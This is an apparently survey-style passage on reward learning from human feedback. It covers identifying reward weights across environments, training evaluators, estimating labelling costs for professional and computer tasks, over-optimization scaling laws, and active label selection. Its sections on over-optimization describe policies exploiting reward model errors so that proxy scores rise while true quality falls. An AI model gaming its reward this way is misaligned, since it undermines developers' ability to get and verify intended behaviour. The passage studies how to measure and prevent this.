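Suppose the true reward is −1 for each step and −8 for each lava cell. Grid 1 has no lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect the total reward of any route. A million perfect labels of routes on this grid would fit a lava weight of −8, 0 or +8 equally well.

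The mistake appears in Grid 2. The direct route takes two steps and crosses the lava, for a true reward of −2 − 8 = −10. The detour takes four steps and earns −4. A reward model that had learned a lava weight of 0 would give the direct route −2 and the detour −4, so it would train the robot to walk through the lava.

One comparison in Grid 2 fixes this. If the evaluator prefers the detour, then −4 must be greater than −2 plus the lava weight, so the weight is below −2. Another grid could set a lower limit. If avoiding the lava there took 14 steps, the evaluator would prefer to cross it, which would show that the weight is above −12.

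Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if the features can vary in a second environment in a way they cannot in the first, some wrong reward will fit all possible feedback from the first environment, and feedback from the second can rule it out.

They also tested a method that chooses environments before questions. It looks for a few environments that together expose every trade-off, then picks the most informative feedback within them. The resulting policies performed almost perfectly on grids not used for teaching. Policies were noticeably worse when the same number of questions was spread at random. In the random version of the lava task, even an emergency stop was more useful than a comparison. Stops happened just before the lava, while two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

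The teacher in these experiments was a program that had access to the true reward and never made mistakes. A developer doesn't know the true reward and can't choose questions this precisely, but they can list the hazards that matter and check whether any labelled pair differs in them. If no pair of legal memos includes an invented citation, the developer can't learn from the lawyers' comparisons how serious one is, no matter how many comparisons they buy.

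### Training evaluators to fit the formula

The usual formula for training a reward model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, so labels can also mislead the model when people judge clips by something else. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn to judge clips by total reward.

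In their game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Two clips might both start with the vehicle 10 moves from the goal. In the first, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, for a total of −2. In the second, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The formula compares these totals, so it predicts that people will prefer the first clip, but many would choose the second because the vehicle is getting closer to the goal.

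Judging by regret would explain that choice. Regret measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. The best total from the start is 50 − 10 = 40. After the first clip the vehicle is 13 moves away, so its best possible total is −2 + 50 − 13 = 35, and the clip's regret is 40 − 35 = 5. The second clip wastes nothing, so its regret is 0.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the scoring rules and then tried three ways of steering their choices towards either total reward or regret:

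- **Showing the numbers.** About 40 people per group saw each clip's total or its regret on screen. Their choices moved clearly towards whichever number they saw. This would not work in practice, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already have the reward.
- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. Both groups' choices fitted the intended formula better than those of an untrained group.
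- **Changing the question.** Nine people per group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" in place of "Which path do you prefer?" The first wording produced a small but statistically significant shift towards total reward. The shift towards regret was too small to distinguish from chance.

A better fit did not always lead to a better reward model. People trained to use total reward did so, but the reward functions learned from their labels performed worse than those from the untrained group. When people trained in one game and labelled clips from another, the training carried over for total reward but not for regret, which is harder to calculate. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to draw attention to the vehicle's final position significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

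People's choices fitted regret fairly well even without training, so a developer could change the formula instead of training the evaluators. The calculation would be more complicated, however, because regret requires an estimate of the best possible play from each situation.

Critics of training evaluators object that it may change what they express. Someone who would otherwise reward progress towards the goal might learn to ignore it, and their labels would then give the reward model no evidence that progress mattered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change only how a person uses their underlying reward to choose, not the reward itself. They could check the result because they had taught participants the reward. For a legal memo or a piece of advice, nobody knows the evaluator's true reward, so a closer fit to the assumed formula for how people choose could mean clearer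 labels or lost information.

It may be impossible to question evaluators without influencing their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system. They argue that labels are better understood as survey responses than as readings of a fixed preference, which implies that even asking "Which do you prefer?" influences the answer.

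They suggest collecting labels under more than one question, because each can reveal something different. Labels based on total reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A developer who trains evaluators could also show the finished policy's work to untrained people. If they dislike behaviour that the trained evaluators' labels favoured, the training has probably changed the goal.

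## Estimating the cost of feedback for text, professional work and computer tasks

The cost of human labels is the product of four numbers:

cost = labels × evaluators per label × hours per judgement × hourly wage

"Labels" is the number of finished labels, each of which may combine judgements from several evaluators. If three lawyers each spend 10 minutes on each of 2,000 memos at $125 an hour, the labels cost 2,000 × 3 × 1/6 × $125 = $125,000. Because the terms multiply, an error in any one of them changes the total by the same proportion. A developer who budgets 10 minutes for each memo when it takes 30 will run out of money after a third of the labels.

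A cost estimate has to include the labels held back for testing. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web, and collected about 21,500 comparisons between its answers. About 16,000 were used to train the final reward models and 5,500 only for evaluation, so testing raised the number of comparisons needed by about a third.

The number of evaluators per label depends on how far the developer can trust one person's judgement. The researchers who trained a model to summarize Reddit posts usually bought one judgement per comparison because they wanted as many labels as possible. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used three people to judge every item because the verdicts had to be reliable enough to test model judges. The hours depend on how much the evaluator has to read and what they have to enter in the interface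 besides a choice. The wage depends on how much training the work takes and how many people have it.

The formula covers only the judging, but someone also has to prepare the tasks. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built 1,320 tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Each task received an average of five human reviews, about 6,600 in all. Sun and colleagues' annotators wrote roughly 1,500 instructions for computer tasks, and about 800 passed their colleagues' checks.

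### What one judgement costs

The table compares the cost of a label across different kinds of work. Estimates that value time at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour are probably too low.

| Work judged | Evaluators | Human time | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Atari clips | Contractors without special knowledge | 3.6 seconds | $0.007 | One person's choice, at the minimum wage |
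| Two summaries of a Reddit post | Trained contractors | About 2–5 minutes | $0.23–$0.57 | One person's choice, at the minimum wage |
| Two legal documents | Practising lawyers | 1.9 minutes | $4–$32 | One person's choice, at $125 or $1,000 an hour |
| One legal document, scored with a rubric | Practising lawyers | 4.7 minutes | $10–$79 | One person's score at the same rates, without the cost of writing the rubric |
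| One session on a computer | Graduate students and senior researchers | 47 minutes | $5.70 | Three people's verdicts and senior review, at the minimum wage |
| A professional deliverable | Experts in the occupation | 109 minutes | $86 | One person's first grading of a task, at median wages |

The Atari figure comes from dividing the five hours and $36 of labelling in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by 5,000 labels. The $36 is an estimate, not the contractors' recorded pay. The $25 for computing covered about a day on a virtual machine that rented for $700 a month.

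The figure for summaries is rougher. The project used about 64,000 comparisons, and its labelers worked "thousands" of hours. That comes to about 2 minutes per comparison if the total was 2,000 hours and 5 minutes if it was 5,000. Labelers spent part of this time writing down what they took each summary to mean, before seeing the original post or comparing the summaries. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post, but it made each label more expensive.

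Grading time differs most between the two kinds of professional work. A lawyer's median comparison took less than 2 minutes, while Patwardhan and colleagues recorded an average of 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given task. Their average over all comparisons was lower, at "over an hour", probably because a grader who already knows the request and its files can judge the next output faster. Their graders also had more to do than the lawyers, since about two-thirds of the tasks came with at least one reference file, some with dozens, and graders had to justify their choices in detail.

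The lawyers' reliance on length may also explain some of their speed. Their instructions encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, so the limit did not force them to finish in two. The formula should therefore use the time an evaluator needs to judge correctly, which may differ from the logged working time. A developer who budgets 2 minutes per legal comparison may pay $4 for a label that could have been produced by counting words.

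Preparing the material well can reduce the hours without making the labels worse. Nakano and colleagues required their model to quote passages from the web pages it used, so that evaluators could check its claims without doing their own research. They note that checking an answer without references often takes expertise even with a search engine, so the quotations can lower the hourly wage as well as the time needed. Avoiding 10 minutes of research per comparison saves about 3,600 hours over 21,500 comparisons. But the model picks the passages, so an evaluator who reads only those may miss evidence against its claims.

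The interface in the same project also let evaluators record observations besides their overall choice, but training used only the choice. Extra questions can make people read more carefully, but each one makes every judgement take longer, so a developer who asks them should know what the answers are for.

### From five hours to 3,900

In each computer session, an AI agent tries to carry out an instruction on a website, a phone or a desktop computer, in up to 100 steps. Sun and colleagues report that producing 1,019 finished labels for these sessions took roughly 800 human hours, or 47 minutes per label. At that rate, 5,000 labels would take about 3,900 hours, which is 785 times as long as 5,000 Atari labels.

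Three differences account for the gap:

- **Time per judgement.** Sun and colleagues' annotators made 3,384 separate judgements. Dividing the 800 hours among them gives 14.2 minutes each, including a share of the senior review. This is 236 times the 3.6 seconds for an Atari label.
- **Evaluators per label.** Three people judged each session, which triples the time.
- **Discarded items.** The annotators labelled 1,128 sessions, but 109 had quality problems and produced no label. This adds another 11%.

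Multiplying these gives 236 × 3 × 1.11, or about 785.

Much of this effort went into quality that a training set might not need. The annotators looked at every screenshot and action and wrote down the reasons for each verdict. They also classified the errors in failed sessions and rated successful ones for efficiency and unwanted side effects. With one annotator per session and no other change, 5,000 labels would take at most about 1,300 hours. But the annotators disagreed on a quarter of the sessions, so many of those single verdicts would be wrong.

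At the minimum wage, 3,900 hours cost about $28,000, compared with $36 for the Atari labels. At $47 an hour, the average rate implied by Patwardhan and colleagues' review costs, the same hours would cost about $185,000.

The work would also take each person about 11 weeks full-time if the 3,900 hours were split equally among nine people, the number Sun and colleagues had. Their team consisted of six annotators, all graduate students in computer science, and three experienced researchers who settled disagreements. A developer could hire more graduate students, but the senior reviewers are harder to replace. A pair of them examined each disputed session together, so 5,000 finished labels would mean about 1,400 disputes and more than 900 reviews for each senior reviewer.

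Computing costs look small beside the cost of expert review. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times as fast as a professional and at 1/474 of the cost. That works out at about 4.5 minutes and $0.76, while an expert review took 109 minutes and cost $86. In the Atari experiments, labour cost only 1.4 times as much as computing, but that figure covers a whole training run, whereas the $0.76 covers a single output. A training run needs many outputs, but if an expert reviews each one at these prices, the reviews still cost more than 100 times as much as the outputs.

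### What evaluators cost and how many there are

Published hourly rates range from near the minimum wage to about 100 times that amount, but most of them are estimates and not actual pay:

| Evaluators | Hourly rate | What the rate represents |
|---|---|---|
| German-speaking crowdworkers | £9 | Actual pay |
| Professionals in 44 occupations | About $47 | US median wages, averaged over the time spent on review |
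| Lawyers recruited through a data company | $125 | Value assigned by the researchers |
| Oncologists | Up to $500 | A figure quoted from earlier work |
| Lawyers at large US firms | $1,000 | Value assigned by the researchers |

The crowdworker rate comes from *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), in which annotators marked the opinions expressed in German restaurant reviews. That work is simpler than comparing chatbot answers, so the rate is a guide only to the lowest pay rates in the market.

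The median wages are probably too low for the task writers, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Patwardhan and colleagues, who recruited them, say that such figures understate the market cost of people with that much experience. If the true rate for graders were twice the median, reviewing one deliverable would cost $172.

The two rates for lawyers come from Yang and colleagues, who valued 242 hours of work at $48,500. The total implies that only about 21 of those hours came from the large firms, yet they make up 43% of the value. The total is an estimate, not a bill, and the large firms' lawyers worked pro bono. Both groups did the same job, so the wage term can vary eightfold for the same task. A developer therefore has to decide whether one hour of a large firm's lawyer's time would give better labels than eight hours of another lawyer's.

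Unell and colleagues report that some tasks take several hours. At the top rate they quote for oncologists, a two-hour judgement could cost $1,000. In a medical case study, they saved $1,041.67, or about two hours of an oncologist's time at that rate, by choosing more carefully which items experts should label.

High pay does not guarantee that enough people are available. Patwardhan and colleagues required the experts who wrote their tasks to have at least four years of experience and to go through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Their graders had to come from the same occupation as the task. A project that covers 44 occupations needs 44 separate groups of evaluators, and extra accountants cannot make up for a shortage of nurses. Even within an occupation, fewer people are qualified to judge a given task. A litigator may be a poor judge of a share purchase, for example,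 so Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise.

Developers may have to recruit widely for medical feedback. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped to develop HealthBench and its 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations per physician. Sun and colleagues' six annotators judged an average of 564 computer sessions each. Doctors who will contribute a few hours are easier to find than doctors who will label full time, but the developer has to train each one.

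If writing and checking one rubric took half an hour, 5,000 rubrics would take 2,500 hours. At the highest rate for oncologists, that would cost $1.25 million, although most doctors would charge less. A rubric applies to every answer to its prompt, so over 100 answers the half hour comes to 18 seconds per answer, plus the time to score it. The same survey reports that models with good average scores remained unreliable in emergencies. Doctors therefore have to spend some of their time on rare cases, which a random sample of prompts would mostly miss.

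Language similarly restricts supply. Donhauser and colleagues describe German as short of data for their task, even though it is one of the most widely spoken languages in Europe. They recruited 30 crowdworkers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, excluding anyone who had taken part in a related study. Experts were scarcer, and had only enough time to label the detailed version of the task, so the researchers derived the labels for the simple version from those.

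They also saved expert time by having one expert correct existing labels instead of labelling from scratch. The expert accepted 1,333 labels, revised 92 and removed 10, so about 7% needed a change. People who correct labels may accept ones they would not have chosen themselves, and that risk was higher here because the expert had helped to curate the original labels.

Cheaper evaluators may need more supervision. Two of the students in the same study misread the guidelines and recorded an opinion on every topic for every review, including topics the reviewer never mentioned. Correcting such a mistake costs much less after the first 20 items than after 200, so the cost of early checks belongs in the budget.

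### How longer tasks change the cost

Tasks that take longer to do usually take longer to judge, but the two times can differ widely. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average time to complete one of their tasks at 404 minutes, so the 109 minutes of review were 27% of the working time. Their summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.49 hours, which would make the review's share 19%. Both averages cover very different jobs. A spreadsheet with one correct total may take a day to build and a minute to check, while a security review may take as long to check as to do.

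If the 27% ratio of judging time to working time held for a task that takes a professional a 40-hour week, judging one attempt would take about 11 hours, and 5,000 labels would take 54,000 hours. At $47 an hour, they would cost about $2.5 million. This estimate is rough because no one has shown that the ratio holds for longer tasks.

A developer can also underestimate the cost by planning around a typical task. Half of Patwardhan and colleagues' 220 tasks took five hours or less, but the longest took 100 hours, so the mean is almost twice the median. Failed attempts raise the cost further when they run longer than successful ones, as they did in Sun and colleagues' computer sessions. A new policy that fails often may therefore cost more to judge than it will after training.

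Longer tasks also provide less information per hour, because a comparison or a verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit however long the task takes. An hour of feedback yields at most 1,000 bits for Atari (from 1,000 labels), 1.3 bits for computer sessions and 0.55 bits for professional deliverables. Written reasons and error categories can add information, but only if the training method uses them.

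The Atari researchers avoided this problem by asking people to compare clips of behaviour, whereas earlier work by Akrour and colleagues used whole trajectories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports about 100 times as many comparisons as that earlier work in less than 10 times as many human hours, so each comparison took less than a tenth of the time. Using clips works when an evaluator can judge a part without seeing the rest. In a contract, clause 40 may contradict a definition in clause 2, and an evaluator who sees only one of them will miss the contradiction.

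Evaluators can also save time by ranking several outputs at once. Four outputs form six pairs, so one ranking gives six comparisons after four readings, while judging six pairs separately would take twelve readings. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders ranked two or more deliverables at a time. The saving is largest when the request and its files take longer to read than the outputs. However, the six comparisons all come from one person's view of the same four outputs, so they are worth less than six independent ones.

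As judging gets slower, it becomes more reasonable to ask experts to do the task instead. In Patwardhan and colleagues' figures, one finished piece of work costs $361, about the same as four reviews. An expert's work gives the policy an example of a good answer, while reviews only compare its current answers. When reviewing takes 90% as long as doing the task, a developer gives up very few reviews by buying demonstrations instead.

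Some reviews may cost the developer almost nothing, because professionals who use an AI system have to check its work anyway. If they accept a deliverable or redo it themselves, that decision is a label. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for this way of working as

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time for review, H the time for a person to do the task, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. Using the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. With GPT-5's times this is (4.5 + 109)/404, or about 28%.

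GPT-5's deliverables beat the professional's 39% of the time, which made the work 1.12 times as fast. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time and would have slowed people down, so few would have used it and produced labels. Free labels of this kind are therefore available only once a policy is fairly good. They may also be biased, since a busy professional might accept work that an independent evaluator would reject.

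### When the outcome takes months

For some work, the best evidence of quality arrives long after the policy has finished. A court, for example, may rule months after a lawyer files a brief. Waiting for the outcome takes very little of an evaluator's time, and the formula leaves out the delay, so it estimates a cost close to zero.

In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, people labelled new clips about every six hours. That schedule allows about 360 rounds of feedback in 90 days, while an outcome that takes 90 days to observe allows only one. By then the policy has usually changed, so the outcome may reflect behaviour that the policy no longer shows. The developer can keep training in the meantime, but without knowing whether the latest changes helped.

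Late outcomes can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues chose not to define the quality of legal work by court rulings, because a strong brief may lose on bad facts and a weak one may win when the law clearly favours its side. Suppose the better of two opposing briefs wins 55% of the time. Each ruling then provides 0.007 bits of information about which brief was better, by the formula used earlier for labels. An evaluator who is right 84% of the time provides 0.37 bits per judgement, as much as about 50 rulings.

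A developer usually has to train on evaluators' judgments of the work itself and check those judgments against outcomes later. Evaluators could judge 1,000 pairs of outputs today, and the developer could later count how often the output they chose turned out better. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 55% accuracy from guessing. This check works poorly for legal briefs, because evaluators might pick the side with the stronger case instead of the better brief. It works better for software fixes, because the developer can run two fixes for the same fault on similar machines for three months and count the failures of each.

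## Planning how many labels to buy, and when

The value of another label depends on how many the developer already has and on how far training has moved the policy since evaluators last judged its outputs. Measuring that value with people would be very expensive, because researchers would have to train many reward models on different amounts of data and have people reliably evaluate the policy trained with each one. Researchers therefore use a large reward model in place of people and treat its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth.

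### Where true quality turns down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first measured account of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from Ouyang and colleagues to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

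Gao and colleagues then optimized against each small model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

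reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the gold reward there is 1.25. Halving β would double the peak reward. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to 60,000.

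More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, but α and β did not vary with the amount of data according to a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, while training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the small models were limited by the number of labels rather than by training time.

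The KL penalty did not make up for missing labels either. It acted like stopping training early and did not change the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### The square root of a logarithm

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, set out to find the missing formula for the amount of data. Their starting point is a simple selection problem. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of 10 random answers is on average 1.54σ above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51σ above it and the best of 1,000 is 3.24σ above it. Each tenfold increase adds less, because very good answers are so rare. The chance that an answer exceeds the mean by z shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2σ²), so finding one takes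 about exp(z²/2σ²) attempts. Solving for z, n attempts reach a height of about

z = σ × √(2 × log n)

Labels limit how many answers a policy can usefully choose among. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the quality of any others. If a share p of the labelled answers is relevant to a new prompt, the policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

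σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is too small, the developer wastes labels, and if it is too large, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Since K is about log N − 1 for best-of-N selection, N can grow roughly in proportion to M.

To test the law, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. These comparisons came from up to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers per prompt. On 128 new prompts, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward that each small model achieved.

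For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the proposed curve, a + b × √log M, fitted the ten results with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A plain logarithm reached 0.990, a square root 0.803 and a straight line 0.571. The results therefore rule out linear growth, but at this size they do not distinguish the proposed curve from a plain logarithm. When random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). With error-free labels and larger reward models, the √log M curve fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin.

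Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500. It raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. The gold reward itself could grow by more or less than that, because the fitted curve also includes the constant a. But the constants do not affect how the improvement divides up along the way:

| Step | Extra comparisons | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 5,400 | 41% |
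| 6,000 to 30,000 | 24,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 to 300,000 | 270,000 | 33% |

If the same law held for legal comparisons at $4 each, the first step would cost $21,600 and the last more than $1 million.

These shares are a rough guide. The gold reward is another model's score, which may not match human judgement, and nobody has tested the law with human labels. Aouad and colleagues also picked the best N using the gold reward, which a developer cannot see. They added data only by adding prompts, so the law describes the effect of covering more prompts, not of collecting more pairs per prompt. However, the close fit down to 600 comparisons suggests that the threshold of 2,000 may not apply to newer models.

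The law also assumes that extra labels are as good as the first ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 carefully checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### More items or more evaluators per item

With a fixed number of labels for training data, it is usually better to label many items once than a few items repeatedly. Suppose evaluators are right 84% of the time and their errors are independent. Three labels on three different pairs then provide 1.10 bits of information in total, while three labels on the same pair provide 0.71, because the later labels often repeat the first.

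*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found, on three datasets of emotion labels, that a second additional vote on an item improved predictions by only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over all the items worked better than concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) likewise found that, for search engines, labelling more queries worked better than labelling more passages per query. Neither paper trained a reward model, but both studied models that, like reward models, must generalize from labelled items to new ones.

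Test data can instead need several ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to reach statistically significant results on datasets about safety and toxicity. People disagree widely on such items, and a single rating cannot show the extent of the disagreement. But an earlier study of machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), found that rating each document once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice.

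The number of labels to buy per item depends on whether a test has to rank systems or decide the winner on each item. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), switching annotator groups reversed the winner on 29.8% of items without changing the order of the models. Two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so buying two labels per item would often leave no majority. A developer could buy one label for each training pair and three or five for each item in a smaller test set that has to be accurate.

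### Labels at the start or throughout training

Labels bought at the start cover outputs from a policy that training then changes. In the 2017 Atari experiments, early labels alone worked badly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why even unlimited early labels may not be enough.

A reward model cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the outputs in the data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better among the labelled ones, so the model may learn that longer is better everywhere. That rule works until the policy writes answers far longer than any the evaluators judged. More labels on the original answers would not correct the rule, because it holds for those answers.

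Ackermann and colleagues reduce the problem without buying labels. They give each old comparison a weight equal to

(new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B)

and retrain the reward model at intervals. If the current policy is four times as likely as the old one to write answer A and half as likely to write B, that comparison counts double. The method beat standard training on summaries and chatbot answers. However, it can only redistribute attention among existing labels. When the policy has moved far, a few comparisons may carry most of the weight, and their random errors then matter much more.

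Fresh labels address the cause directly. Using their formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a retrained reward model each time, would add

β × d × log k

to the gold reward. Under this formula, going from one round to two is worth as much as going from four to eight. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

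Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with simulated labels on 1,000 instructions per round. Over-optimization decreased across rounds, but the gains faded after the third for most methods, and a little remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked much better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. With this approach, later rounds had more labels as well as newer ones, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of data alone.

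The evidence from real language models is mostly indirect. Lambert writes that the need for labels on the current model's outputs "is not well documented", although reports on early versions of Claude and Llama 2 describe several useful rounds of training. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), an older experiment with simulated labels, found that spending more of the budget in the early rounds worked better.

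Hiring also limits the number of rounds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, a new batch of 10,000 would take three to five weeks, and the developer would have to either pause training or keep training the policy without the new labels. A large first batch followed by two or three smaller ones fits the simulations and this constraint.

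### Random or selected comparisons

Active selection means letting software choose which outputs people judge, in the hope that each label will improve the reward model more. It has had mixed results in games, robotics and language models.

The clearest failure comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They selected the prompts on which the policy's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. This brought no consistent improvement over random choice, and each round of selection and training took 20.2 times as long. The extra computing would cost little compared with expert reviews at $86 each, but selection did not reliably reduce the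 number of reviews needed.

Selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B, a small model, was trained on random pairs to avoid harmful answers, some runs collapsed, and its score on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points on average. With selected pairs, the score barely changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, obtained better results by selecting among answers from 30 different models. They labelled one pair per prompt and compared several ways of choosing it. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a reward-model benchmark and on an average of four tests of a policy trained with DPO:

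| Pairs chosen for labelling | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two answers that both look strong (Double Thompson Sampling) | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| One small and one large Qwen model, with no labels | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than choosing at random for the reward model and worse for the policy. Looking for the two best answers did worse than random on both, because two strong answers are often too similar for a comparison to be very informative.

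Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons of pairs with a large gap produced better policies than training on 60,000 random ones. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match training on the full dataset. A developer who plans to train a reward model should budget for the smaller saving.

The two studies' results may differ because their candidate answers did. Oh and colleagues drew every answer from the policy in training, so the candidates were probably similar in quality. The other study used thirty models of very different sizes, whose answers differ more in quality. A developer who wants labels on the current policy's outputs is closer to Oh and colleagues' situation. Both studies used AI models as labelers, so neither shows how selection affects human errors.

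Other results are more favourable. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over existing methods in reward-model accuracy and best-of-N selection. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that a reward model that scores each step of a solution performed better when trained on 256,000 selected examples than on the same number of random ones. Selection may suit this task well because many steps are routine and only a few contain the mistake. In simulations, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that an adaptive method did best when labels were limited and another did best when they were almost unlimited.

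Selection can also shift effort from collecting labels to preparing them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends that when human labels are scarce, evaluators should pick the best of several candidate answers, which then becomes one side of a comparison. The paper says picking the best takes log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight answers takes three rounds but seven comparisons. The method is cheap for images, which people can judge at a glance, but seven comparisons of legal memos would quickly use up the budget.

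### Wide coverage or hard cases

Evaluators' time can be better spent on easier cases. The reward model has the most to learn from hard cases, but evaluators often find them hard too. If the reward model considers two answers equally likely to be better and evaluators are right 60% of the time, a label carries 0.03 bits of information. If the reward model is 80% sure and evaluators are right 95% of the time, a label carries 0.49 bits, about 17 times as much, because evaluators can reliably catch the reward model's mistakes. With the same evaluator accuracy, the figure drops to 0.04 bits if the reward model is already 99% sure.

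This may explain why published advice conflicts. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends labeling pairs with a small predicted difference in reward, while Melikidze and colleagues recommend pairs with a large one. The 2024 experiments used a simulated evaluator, which, unlike people, can judge close pairs as reliably as easy ones. *ActiveDPO* (2025) adds that the best pairs to label change during training. Early on, a large predicted difference is often wrong and a label can correct it, but later the prediction is usually right and the label adds little. According to the paper, all selection methods should perform about the same when labels are very noisy.

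Reward models also need varied answers to train on. Pairing a small Qwen model with a large one gave the best policy in the table but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity. Random selection did comparatively well for reward models, probably because it covers many kinds of answer.

Random sampling can still miss rare hazards, such as invented citations in legal memos. A reasonable plan is to spend most of the budget on a random sample of prompts and reserve a fixed share for known hazards and for cases where evaluators can correct the reward model. A pilot can show which hard cases in that share experts judge reliably. Labels for the other hard cases are a poor use of the budget, even when the reward model is very uncertain about them.

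### Signs that the labels have run out

Rising reward with falling human approval is the most direct sign that the existing labels no longer describe the policy's behaviour. A developer can check for this by saving a copy of the policy at intervals and having evaluators compare each copy's answers with the previous one's, without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If the reward has risen and evaluators choose the newer copy's answers only 42% of the time, further training against that reward model is making the policy worse.

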